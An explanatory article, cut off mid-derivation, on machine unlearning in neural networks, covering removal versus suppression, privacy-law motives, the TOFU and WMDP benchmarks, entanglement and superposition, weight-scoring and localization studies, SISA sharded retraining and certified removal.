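# Unlearning in neural networks: removing concepts by changing the weights, and why it is harder when the architecture changes

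## What does it mean for a neural network to forget?

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to remove information or abilities from a trained neural network without retraining it from scratch. The target may be one person's medical records, a copyrighted novel, knowledge of virology or the ability to write working malware. People use "forgetting" loosely and do not always want the same thing removed.

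A neural network is a large set of numbers, its weights, together with a recipe for combining those numbers with an input to produce an output. In a language model the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program feeds in an example, measures the error with a loss function (high when the network gave the right continuation a low probability), and works out for each weight which direction of change would lower the loss. Then it moves every weight a little in that direction:

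$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \, \ell(x_t; \theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the weights at step $t$, $x_t$ is the example (in practice a small batch), $\ell$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size. This update is called gradient descent, and to train a large language model, the program repeats it over trillions of words.

Training on the example $x_t$ changes the weights slightly, and the next step starts from the changed weights. After training, the program that runs the network uses the weights and never opens the training files. Deleting a file from the dataset therefore changes neither the network nor its outputs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the weights with a database, noting that a developer can find a record in a training dataset and remove it before training, but cannot find and remove that record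 from the weights afterwards.

### Blocking, deleting and changing the weights

Suppose a chatbot gives out a woman's home address. Its operator could add a filter that blocks any output that looks like the address, or a hidden instruction not to discuss her. This takes little work and is often good enough, but the weights stay as they were, and anyone with a copy of them can run the network without the filter. Bogen and colleagues also point out that a filter for pictures of Spiderman must be able to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole still holds the concept even if the image model inside it does not.

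The operator could instead delete a record from an external store. Many chatbots search documents or saved conversations when a question comes in and add what they find to the input. If the address came from there, deleting the record removes that source, but any copy of the address in the weights remains.

The operator could instead change the weights, which is unlearning in the strict sense. But changing the weights doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge. Further training can teach a network to answer "I don't know" to questions about the woman while the address remains recoverable by other means. This is called suppression, where the network stops expressing knowledge that its weights still hold. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts methods by whether their designers intend removal or suppression, and reports growing evidence that many methods built for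 removal actually suppress. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and adds that changing the parameters does not by itself establish success.

Researchers usually judge unlearning by comparison with a network trained without the data to be forgotten. Let $D$ be the training data. The forget set $D_f$ is the part whose influence someone wants removed, and the retain set $D_r = D \setminus D_f$ is everything else, on which the network must perform as before. If $A$ is the training procedure, the original network has weights $\theta = A(D)$ and the retrained reference has weights $\theta_{-f} = A(D_r)$. An unlearning method starts from $\theta$ and aims to reach something like $\theta_{-f}$ with much less computation than retraining. Since training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), exact unlearning,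 the strict form of the requirement, means producing the same distribution of possible networks as retraining. Certified unlearning relaxes this to a proven bound on the difference between the two distributions.

Retraining is a sensible standard, but it is hard to apply to large language models. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note that the retrained model usually does not exist, because retraining costs too much and outside auditors cannot access the proprietary data. That leaves a looser goal, which is that the network should no longer hold the content of the forget set but should keep everything else.

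### Three goals under one word

The definitions above work well when the goal is to remove the influence of particular training examples. For example, if a patient withdraws consent, the hospital identifies her records, and those records are the forget set.

Often the request is instead to forget a subject, such as everything about a certain person, a book, or Spiderman. Qiu and colleagues call this entity-level unlearning, and describe the usual method as collecting or writing texts about the entity and treating them as the forget set. It is hard to decide where the subject's boundary lies. Removing every copyrighted picture of Spiderman one can find would still leave in photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Bogen and colleagues observe that removing everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would lose a great deal that nobody wanted to lose.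 Each choice of boundary gives a different retrained reference, so there is no single standard to measure against. Xu and colleagues also point out that the facts in question may come from records that nobody has identified, and a convenient forget set can leave some of them out.

The remaining goal is to remove an ability or a behaviour, such as finding security holes in software or producing insults. It may be impossible to identify which training examples are responsible. For example, a network may learn to find security holes partly from ordinary programming manuals.

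A model can meet one of these goals without meeting another, as an example from Bogen and colleagues shows. A developer trains a model on data about many people, one of whom asks for her records to be removed. The developer retrains from scratch without them, which is the most thorough method possible. This fully meets the first standard, because records the new network never received cannot influence its weights. But the training data still contain people who resemble her. A user enters publicly known facts about her, for example her age group and address, and asks about her health. The model correctly infers her health status by combining those facts with patterns it learned from the similar people.

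Even if the developer makes no mistake, a model retrained without the woman's records can still guess at her health from demographic details. Removing her records is therefore not enough if the aim is for the model to reveal nothing about her health. To make the model unable to guess, the developer would have to remove its general ability to infer health from such details, which she did not ask for and which would make answers about everyone else worse. Conversely, a model trained to refuse every question about her might satisfy her completely in practice, even though her records still influence its weights.

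### Where the idea came from, and who wants it

Researchers have worked on removing single examples from simpler classifiers, under the name "decremental learning", for more than twenty years. They usually date the present field from 2015, when Cao and Yang argued in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* that users may want a system to forget their data and everything derived from it, which they called the data's lineage. Cao and Yang also had a security motive. If an attacker slips crafted examples into an anomaly detector's training data, the detector must forget them before it is safe to use again. Later researchers also wanted to remove copyrighted material (the New York Times and other newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles) and hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological weapons.

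Privacy law is probably the main reason researchers study unlearning. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection regulation, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. Researchers often interpret this right as covering trained models as well as datasets. Bogen and colleagues caution that this interpretation is still open to debate, and that destroying a whole model at one person's request would be an extreme reading of the law, since the model was also trained on data from thousands of other people.

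The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) took a middle position in Opinion 28/2024, concluding that a model trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous and leaving national authorities to assess each case. Velli's (2024) commentary explains that if a developer processed data unlawfully, the people concerned can request erasure under Article 17 and an authority can order deletion on its own initiative, though deleting data from a trained model may be technically complex. The opinion also gives developers a reason to actually remove personal data from their models. *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, says that unlawful processing during development should not affect the lawfulness of a model's later use if the developer can show that the model is now anonymous and that its use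 involves no personal data. In one enforcement case, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, but Xu and colleagues report that the decision was set aside after a successful court challenge.

These motives do not all call for the same outcome. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, whereas keeping a chatbot from explaining something dangerous may only require controlling its outputs. That seems right for a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, but it is much less convincing for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot control that model's outputs.

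### Two benchmarks

Two sets of test questions come up constantly in this literature. One is the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (*TOFU*), which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built from 200 invented authors. They fixed attributes for each author, such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions, and had the language model GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each, 4,000 pairs in all. In a trial run without fixed attributes, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and their book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". The experimenter first trains an existing language model on all 200 authors and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Further questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general world facts show how far the damage spreads. Because the authors are invented, the model cannot have learned about them elsewhere.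 The retrained reference also takes little compute, since one only has to train the same starting model on the authors to be kept. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried was effective. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models. TOFU's weakness is that the model learns about the authors late, in one short burst and from text of one kind, whereas real people and subjects are scattered through the original training data.

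The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, tests this kind of scattered knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Experts wrote them to cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need, and the consortium filtered out anything too sensitive to publish. The benchmark measures how much hazardous knowledge a model has and tests methods for removing it. The model already has this knowledge from its original training, so experimenters don't have to teach it first. But this also makes it too expensive to retrain a model without the knowledge as a reference. Experimenters instead look for accuracy that falls towards 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, while scores hold up on a general test, often MMLU,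 which has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a recent language model, still uses the WMDP chemistry questions, but warns that a high score does not by itself demonstrate an operational ability to make chemical weapons. Similarly, a low score after unlearning shows only that the model picks wrong answers, and other tests are needed to show that the knowledge, let alone the ability, has gone.

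### Networks that do not stay put

The discussion so far assumes that a network's weights stay fixed after something is removed and the result is tested, but many networks in use keep changing. A network has a dynamic architecture if its modules (blocks of weights that work as a unit), the connections among them, or the choice of which modules are active can change after its first training. This includes changes in the strength of connections, so a network whose weights keep changing also counts.

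A network may keep learning after a concept has been removed. In continual learning, training tasks arrive one after another, and each changes weights that an earlier removal had set. Xu and colleagues therefore treat persistence, meaning whether a removal still holds after later updates, as something to test separately from whether the removal worked initially.

In a mixture-of-experts network, a small router sends each input to a few of many parallel modules, called experts. Two questions about the same subject can therefore pass through different weights, and a test that uses only some of the experts gives little information about the others.

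People may also add, swap or merge modules. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a trained network. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes the common LoRA type, which leaves an existing weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$ instead of $W_0x$. If the unlearning took place only in $B$ and $A$, detaching the adapter restores the original layer and everything it held. Model merging combines several trained networks or adapters by arithmetic on their weights, such as averaging, and one of them may never have gone through unlearning.

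## Why can the weights that hold a concept not simply be deleted?

The weights that hold what a network knows about Spiderman cannot simply be set to zero, because they also hold other knowledge. Ordinary training does nothing to keep subjects apart. *Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) calls the result entanglement, meaning that details of single training examples end up in the same weights as patterns that hold across many examples. Each concept is therefore spread across many weights and shares them with other concepts.

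### More concepts than neurons

A neuron is a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and passes on one number. If each concept needed its own neuron, a layer of 1,000 neurons could represent only 1,000 concepts. Networks seem to represent many more by giving each concept a pattern across many neurons, which is a direction in the space of the layer's outputs. Researchers call this superposition. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The small overlaps between these directions do little harm as long as few concepts are active at once.

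Two neurons and three concepts are enough to see the problem. Give the concepts three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (0,\,1), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2},\,-\tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2},\,-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When a concept is present in the input, the layer outputs its vector, and when two are present it outputs the sum of their vectors. The next layer computes a reading for each concept by taking the dot product of this output with that concept's vector. The dot product of any two different vectors here is $-\tfrac12$, so if only concept 2 is present, the three readings are $-\tfrac12$, $1$ and $-\tfrac12$. If the next layer sets negative readings to zero, as many networks do, they become $0$, $1$ and $0$, which correctly shows that only concept 2 is present.

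Deleting concept 1 means removing the part of every output that lies along $v_1$, which in this layout sets the second neuron's output to zero. This removes concept 1, but it also shrinks $v_2$ to $(-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, 0)$ and $v_3$ to $(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, 0)$, so the reading for either concept when present alone falls from $1$ to $\tfrac34$. The two vectors also now point in opposite directions. Before the deletion, an input containing both concepts gave a reading of $\tfrac12$ for each. Afterwards the vectors cancel and both readings are zero, so the network misses both concepts whenever they appear together.

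Suppose instead that someone tries to delete concept 2 by silencing the first neuron, where most of $v_2$ lies. Both $v_2$ and $v_3$ become $(0, -\tfrac12)$. The reading for concept 2 falls only to a quarter of its original value, and the network can no longer distinguish concept 2 from concept 3.

A less damaging option is to leave the two neurons alone and cut only the weights that read off concept 1, which does not harm the other concepts. But the layer's output still carries concept 1, and anyone who attaches a new readout can recover it, so this suppresses the concept rather than removing it.

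In general, removing one direction reduces another concept's reading by a fraction $\cos^2\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between them. At a cosine of 0.1, the loss is only 1%. But a subject like virology takes up many directions, and closely related subjects probably lie at smaller angles to them than unrelated subjects do. The losses can therefore add up in the related subjects, where they matter most.

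*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, September 2026) was the first direct test of whether entanglement makes unlearning more damaging. Wybitul and colleagues trained six small language models (254 million weights each) on the English Wikipedia. They varied the share of training steps that used a method for confining biology to chosen weights, so that the models' internal representations of biology overlapped with those of everything else to different degrees. They tried to remove biology from all six models with three standard methods. At the same amount of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much performance on the retained text as the least entangled ones under two of the methods. Under the third it lost 1.3 times as much, and the error bars overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that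 their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models along with entanglement. But unlike earlier tests, this one used the same data and unlearning methods throughout.

### Scoring each weight

Even if most weights are shared, some may matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set. The usual way to look for them is the diagonal Fisher score, the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to a weight. For weight $i$ and a set of examples $S$,

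$$F_i(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \left( \frac{\partial \ell(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2$$

The score uses squared gradients because, in a trained network, some examples push a weight up and others push it down, so their gradients roughly cancel. Gradients of $+2$ and $-2$ average to zero, which would make the weight look unimportant, but their squares average to 4. A high score means that the loss on $S$ is sensitive to small changes in that weight.

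One computes the score once on the forget set and once on the retain set. Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, warn against comparing the two numbers directly. The forget set is small and its gradients are large, so a raw comparison would assign almost every weight to the forget side. They first divide each score by a cutoff taken from its own distribution, and then sort the weights into four groups:

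| High score on | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Retain set only | Freeze during the deletion |
| Forget set only | Reset to fresh random values |
| Both, with neither clearly ahead | Change with care |
| Neither | Leave free for new learning |

Only the second group can be deleted in the simple sense. For the contested weights, let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the loss on the forget set and on a sample of the retain set. Vahedifar and colleagues move the weights so as to raise the forget loss, but first take out the part of the step that would also change the retain loss:

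$$g_\perp = g_f - \frac{\langle g_f, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

A very small step along $g_\perp$ leaves the loss on the retain sample unchanged. This guarantee weakens with larger steps and doesn't cover retained examples outside the sample.

Two well-known methods, both published in 2024 and both used mainly on image models, rely on scores of this kind. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) compares a weight's Fisher score on the forget set with its score on the whole training set $D$. If the first is more than $\alpha$ times the second, SSD shrinks the weight:

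$$\theta_i \leftarrow \beta_i\,\theta_i, \qquad \beta_i = \min\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{F_i(D)}{F_i(D_f)},\; 1\right)$$

With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight that scores 50 on the forget set and 2 overall keeps 4% of its value, while one that scores 15 and 2 is unchanged. SSD needs no further training. Shrinking a weight in proportion to its scores is a compromise, because the weight usually helps the model handle the retained data too.

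SalUn (saliency unlearning) uses the gradient only to decide which weights may change. It computes the gradient of a forgetting loss, marks the weights whose gradient exceeds a threshold in absolute value, and freezes the rest. An ordinary unlearning procedure, such as training on the forget set with random labels, then updates the marked weights. Vahedifar and colleagues tested their own method against SalUn and a random choice of weights on the task of stopping the image generator Stable Diffusion from producing nudity. They report that their method beat the closest competitor.

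Comparison with a random choice of weights is important because updating fewer weights may limit the damage, whichever ones they are. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on two language models of 7 and 8 billion weights, using TOFU's invented authors. They tested three published methods that score weights by activations or gradients, but not SSD or SalUn. For each, they let an unlearning method change only the top-scoring 10% of weights, then compared the result with changing a random 10%. The random choice gave the better trade-off between forgetting and retention in every case, though in one the gap was tiny (0.529 against 0.525 on their main measure). Lee and colleagues had to adapt two of the scoring methods to fit the comparison, which may have made those two less effective.

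A Fisher score is also limited because it describes small changes to one weight while all the others stay fixed, whereas deletion makes large changes to many weights at once.

### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

The scores may be poor, and removal might work with a better way of finding the knowledge. The argument about this began with editing, in which researchers change a single fact in a model. The standard tool for finding facts was causal tracing. In one example, a model given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When researchers add random noise to the words "The Space Needle", the probability drops to 0.001. They then copy the original internal values back in at one place, leaving the noise elsewhere, and measure how much of the probability returns. If much of it returns, that place carries information about the fact.

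In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layers that causal tracing picks out are the best ones to edit. They edited 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, using ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one weight matrix in one layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edit worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. They expected tracing to be more useful for erasing a fact than for replacing it, but across erasure and three other variants, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

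One explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to. An edit in one layer can then override what another layer contributes. Deletion is also harder because of the "hydra effect", in which later layers change their outputs and partly compensate when an experimenter switches off one layer. A deletion in the right place may therefore still fail. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes a case of the converse mistake, in which edits seem to give strong evidence for a location that is clearly wrong.

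Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing finds the wrong components. It selects those with the most effect on the output, which favours the parts that read a fact out, like the readout weights in the toy case. They looked for the earlier layers that look the fact up. Using facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to guess the sport from the model's internal values after each layer. They concluded that the model was looking the fact up in the layers where the guesses suddenly improved, and edited only those layers.

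They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the removed information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The classifiers could also still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers after tracing-guided edits. This is good evidence that the choice of layers matters, but the relearning result comes from only one task, because in the others the facts came back too easily or not at all, whichever layers had been edited.

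Guo and colleagues still had to infer where the facts were stored. Lee and colleagues avoided this by choosing which weights would learn them. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set, then taught it the forget set while allowing only a randomly chosen 10% of certain weight vectors to change. They then compared unlearning in those vectors with unlearning in a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two models, they found no significant difference (every p-value was above 0.3). They also trained each group of vectors to reproduce the internal outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set. The match was about as good with the other vectors as with those that had learned the forget set.

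Lee and colleagues measured how much the model forgot and retained, but did not test whether the knowledge came back after further training, so their result does not necessarily contradict that of Guo and colleagues. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test. The researchers planted the personal details of invented people in known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion weights, and measured whether unlearning methods changed those weights more than others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of three existing methods, SimNPO, scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model. The model's outputs nevertheless looked almost as free of the planted details as they did with an "oracle" method, which was given the right weights and scored 0.915.

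The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models briefly on other people's details and then questioned them repeatedly. The oracle leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses, but it only tied with SimNPO on phone numbers and driving licences. The oracle also used a different loss function from SimNPO, so its advantage on email addresses may not come entirely from changing the right weights. A cleaner test would apply the same loss to the right weights and to random ones, then try to recover the knowledge.

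*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) also supports the view that a concept can be located in particular weights. In two language models, existing unlearning methods barely changed the vectors that encoded a concept, but destroying those vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to attack.

*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the most recent result, found that the place where a fact is stored is often not the better place to edit. Qian and colleagues planted facts in known places and used a score that located them very well, at 0.981 on the same scale. Yet editing where the fact was stored was better for only 17 of 36 targets. Editing through a LoRA adapter was better for 35 of the 36, including at least 18 whose facts were stored elsewhere. The best place also depends on the loss function. When Qian and colleagues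 selected weights separately for two closely related unlearning losses, only about 14% of the weights selected for either loss were selected for both.

One method scores each group of weights by the predicted effect of applying the planned update to that group alone. If $u$ is the update direction and $g$ the gradient of some loss, a small step restricted to one group changes that loss in proportion to $-\langle g, u\rangle$, taken over the weights in the group. The score rises with predicted forgetting and falls with predicted damage to retained behaviour. It is also lower for groups where the change would not be specific to the concept. In tests on LACUNA, the method did better on average than the selected rivals under two of three unlearning losses, but several simpler methods did better under the third.

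Current evidence suggests that knowing where a model stores knowledge helps little if a developer only wants the model to stop giving certain answers. It may help more if the knowledge must stay removed. However, the experiments that suggest this used sports facts and planted personal details. A subject that a model learned from thousands of scattered documents may not have such a definite location.

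## When can forgetting be exact or proved?

Retraining from scratch without the forget set is the only method that needs no proof, because the new network never receives the deleted examples. But it is slow. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) confirmed in *Machine Unlearning* that training time grows in proportion to the number of examples. Removing one record from a million and retraining therefore takes almost as long as the original training, and the developer has to retrain again at the next request.

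One record's effect can't be subtracted without a lot of computation, because each training step builds on the last. Reversing the record's own update would leave its effects on all later updates in place.

### Retraining only a part

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed limiting in advance how far a record's influence can spread. Their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), works as follows:

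1. Divide the training data at random into separate shards.
2. Train one network on each shard, with no exchange of information between the networks.
3. Cut each shard into slices. Train on the first slice and save the weights, then continue on the first two slices and save again, and so on until the whole shard is in use.
4. To answer a query, run all the networks and take a majority vote.
5. To delete a record, find its shard and slice, load the weights saved just before that slice came in, and repeat the training from there without the record.

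This is exact unlearning, because the result has the same distribution as training the whole collection of networks without the record. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) adds the condition that people must choose their deletions without reacting to the models already published. Otherwise, their requests may depend on how the data was split into shards. Drawing each shard independently of the others makes guarantees possible for such requests too.

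Slicing saves less than a third of the retraining on average, because the late stages take the most computation and almost always need repeating. With four slices, the training stages take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of computation, or 10 in total. Deleting a record from the first slice means repeating all 10 units, and from the later slices 9, 7 or 4. The average is 7.5, a saving of one quarter, and adding more slices brings the saving closer to one third.

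Shards save much more, as long as few people ask. With 10 shards, one deletion means retraining one network on a tenth of the data. But a shard escapes a random deletion with probability 0.9, and escapes 20 of them with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. The expected number of shards affected by 20 deletions is

$$10\,(1 - 0.9^{20}) \approx 8.8$$

A developer who collects 20 requests and handles them together therefore repeats about 88% of the training. Handling them one at a time takes about twice as much training as the original run, still far less than 20 full retrainings. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the saving from batches disappears once there are about three times as many requests as shards. They consider this tolerable because published figures on requests to Google suggest that people ask to have about one data point in a million removed.

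That defence works for individual withdrawals but not for subjects. A subject that appears in thousands of documents will be in every shard, so removing it means retraining everything. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) applies SISA to a whole class of images in a small network, using structured subsets of the data to keep the retraining local. Such grouping helps only if the developer can predict what someone will want removed. Bourtoule and colleagues also considered putting data from the people most likely to request removal into separate, small shards, but warned that this could make the predictions less fair.

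Smaller shards also reduce accuracy. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on a dataset of purchases and on photographs of house numbers. It was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 deletions from the purchases, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 deletions from the house numbers. On ImageNet, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and the correct class was among its top five guesses 19.45 percentage points less often. ImageNet has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so each of the 20 networks had only about 64 photographs per class to learn from. Averaging the networks' probabilities instead of counting votes recovered about four points.

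Bourtoule and colleagues avoided most of the loss in accuracy by starting every network from one already trained on ImageNet and using SISA only for a further, smaller dataset. With 10 shards, top-1 accuracy was then about 4 percentage points lower than with a single shard. In principle, a developer could do the same for a language model by freezing a public model, training one adapter per shard and averaging their predictions for the next word. Deleting an example would then require retraining only one adapter. But the guarantee would cover only the data used for the adapters, not anything the frozen model had learned earlier, and with 10 shards, producing each word would take ten runs of the model instead of one.

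### What a certificate promises

Certified unlearning puts a proven bound on the difference from retraining. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, measured the difference with two numbers, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. Let $U$ be the unlearning procedure, which takes the trained weights, the data and the forget set. For every set $T$ of possible weights, it must satisfy

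$$P\big[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in T\big] \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\, P\big[A(D_r) \in T\big] + \delta$$

and the same inequality must hold with the two probabilities exchanged.

The set $T$ can stand for any test on the weights. Suppose a test for traces of a patient's records gives a false alarm on 1% of networks that were never trained on them. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the test can flag at most about 2.7% of the unlearned networks, so an attacker learns little from it. With $\epsilon = 10$, the factor $e^\epsilon$ is about 22,000, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

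The inequality comes from differential privacy, which applies it to training itself, so that adding or removing any one example barely changes the distribution of resulting networks. A network trained this way needs no unlearning, since it hardly depends on any single example. But most differentially private models lose a lot of accuracy, because the training protects every example in advance, whereas certified unlearning only has to deal with the examples that someone asks to delete. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and looks up the closest one, is not differentially private, yet deleting an example from it is trivial. Differential privacy also weakens for groups, so a guarantee of $\epsilon = 0.01$ for one example becomes $\epsilon = 10$ for a forget set of 1,000.

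A later paper, *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025), replaces the reference in the inequality, $A(D_r)$, with the result of running the same unlearning procedure on a retrained network. A procedure that overwrote every weight with random numbers would satisfy this version exactly. The certificate therefore does not guarantee that the network is still accurate, as Dolgova and Stich (2026) point out in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*.

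### Removing an example with one Newton step

Guo and colleagues gave a certified method for linear classifiers. Such a classifier has a weight vector $w$ and minimises

$$L(w; D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w^\top x_i,\, y_i) + \frac{\lambda n}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the correct answer and the last term penalises large weights. The loss $\ell$ is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards. Together with the penalty, this gives $L$ a single minimum $w^*$, where its gradient is zero.

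Now remove example $n$. It contributed $\Delta = \nabla \ell(w^{*\top} x_n, y_n) + \lambda w^*$ to the gradient at $w^*$, so without it the gradient there is $-\Delta$. The new minimum lies where the gradient is zero again. Close to $w^*$, moving to a new point $w$ changes the gradient by about $H(w - w^*)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the remaining loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes its curvature. Setting $-\Delta + H(w - w^*)$ to zero gives the Newton step:

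$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta$$

A simple example is a model with a single number $w$, a loss of $\tfrac12 (w-y)^2$ for each data point, and no penalty. For the data 1, 2 and 6, the best $w$ is the average, 3. For removing the 6, $\Delta = 3 - 6 = -3$ and $H = 2$, because each remaining point contributes 1. The step gives $3 - \tfrac32 = 1.5$, which is exactly the average of 1 and 2.

The step is exact here because the loss is quadratic and its curvature is the same everywhere. With other losses the curvature changes along the way, and the step lands slightly off the new minimum. Write $s = H^{-1}\Delta$ for the step. The gradient left over at $w^-$ equals the change in curvature multiplied by $s$. If the inputs have length at most 1 and the second derivative of $\ell$ changes at a rate of at most $\gamma$, the change in curvature is at most $\gamma(n-1)\lVert s\rVert$. The penalty term guarantees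 a curvature of at least $\lambda(n-1)$ in every direction. If no example's gradient is longer than $C$, then $\Delta$ is no longer than $2C$ and $s$ no longer than $2C/\lambda(n-1)$. Therefore

$$\lVert \nabla L(w^-; D_r)\rVert \;\le\; \gamma (n-1) \lVert s\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2 (n-1)}$$

The leftover shrinks as the dataset grows, but even a small one can reveal the deleted example. Guo and colleagues describe a weight that only one training example affects. Without that example the weight is exactly zero, so any nonzero value shows that the example was in the training data.

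To hide the leftover gradient, the method adds a random term $b^\top w$ to the loss before training. If removal leaves a gradient $u$, the weights exactly minimize the loss with $b - u$ in place of $b$, so proper retraining could have produced them from a slightly different random draw. If the noise has a large spread compared with $u$, an observer can hardly tell removal from retraining. For leftover gradients of length at most $\epsilon'$ and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $c\,\epsilon'/\epsilon$, the certificate holds with $\delta = 1.5\,e^{-c^2/2}$. For example, at $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, the standard deviation must be about 4.4 times the length of the largest possible leftover gradient.

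Each removal leaves some error, and these errors add up. The noise can mask only a limited total, so the developer must retrain once the errors exceed it. Guo and colleagues tested this on a million photographs of scenes, using a frozen network trained on other, public photographs to turn each picture into features for a linear classifier. Making the classifier able to support more than 10,000 removals before retraining lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took 0.48 seconds to compute, compared with 124 seconds for training. In another test, on handwritten digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s were the hardest to remove because they had changed the weights most.

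### Why the proof fails for deep networks

The proof needs the loss to have a guaranteed minimum curvature, and so does the proof for "descent to delete", another method for convex losses. The variant in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) continues training on the retained data until the gradient is shorter than a threshold $\tau$, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $2\tau\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}/(\lambda\epsilon)$, where $\lambda$ is the minimum curvature. The required noise grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

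The loss of a deep network has no such minimum. It is flat in some directions, so $H$ has no inverse, and curves downwards in others, where a Newton step can increase the loss. Training also usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, so the gradient without example $n$ is no longer $-\Delta$. Even a perfect step to a nearby minimum would not be enough, because retraining from random weights may end at a quite different one. The Hessian is also impractically large, with about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries for a model with 7 billion weights.

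Researchers have tried to relax these requirements with approximate Newton steps, updates restricted to the most important weights, and noisy gradient descent, according to Ren and colleagues. Most earlier proofs for non-convex losses still assume smoothness, meaning a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Koloskova and colleagues note that many also require the value of this limit to be known. One method they discuss, Rewind-to-Delete, needs noise that grows exponentially with the limit. Another proof assumes that the loss has a unique minimum, which rules out almost every neural network in use.

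Koloskova and colleagues remove these assumptions with noisy fine-tuning on the retained data:

$$\theta_0 = \mathrm{clip}_{C_0}(\theta), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\big(\mathrm{clip}_{C_1}(g_t) + \lambda\theta_t\big) + \xi_t$$

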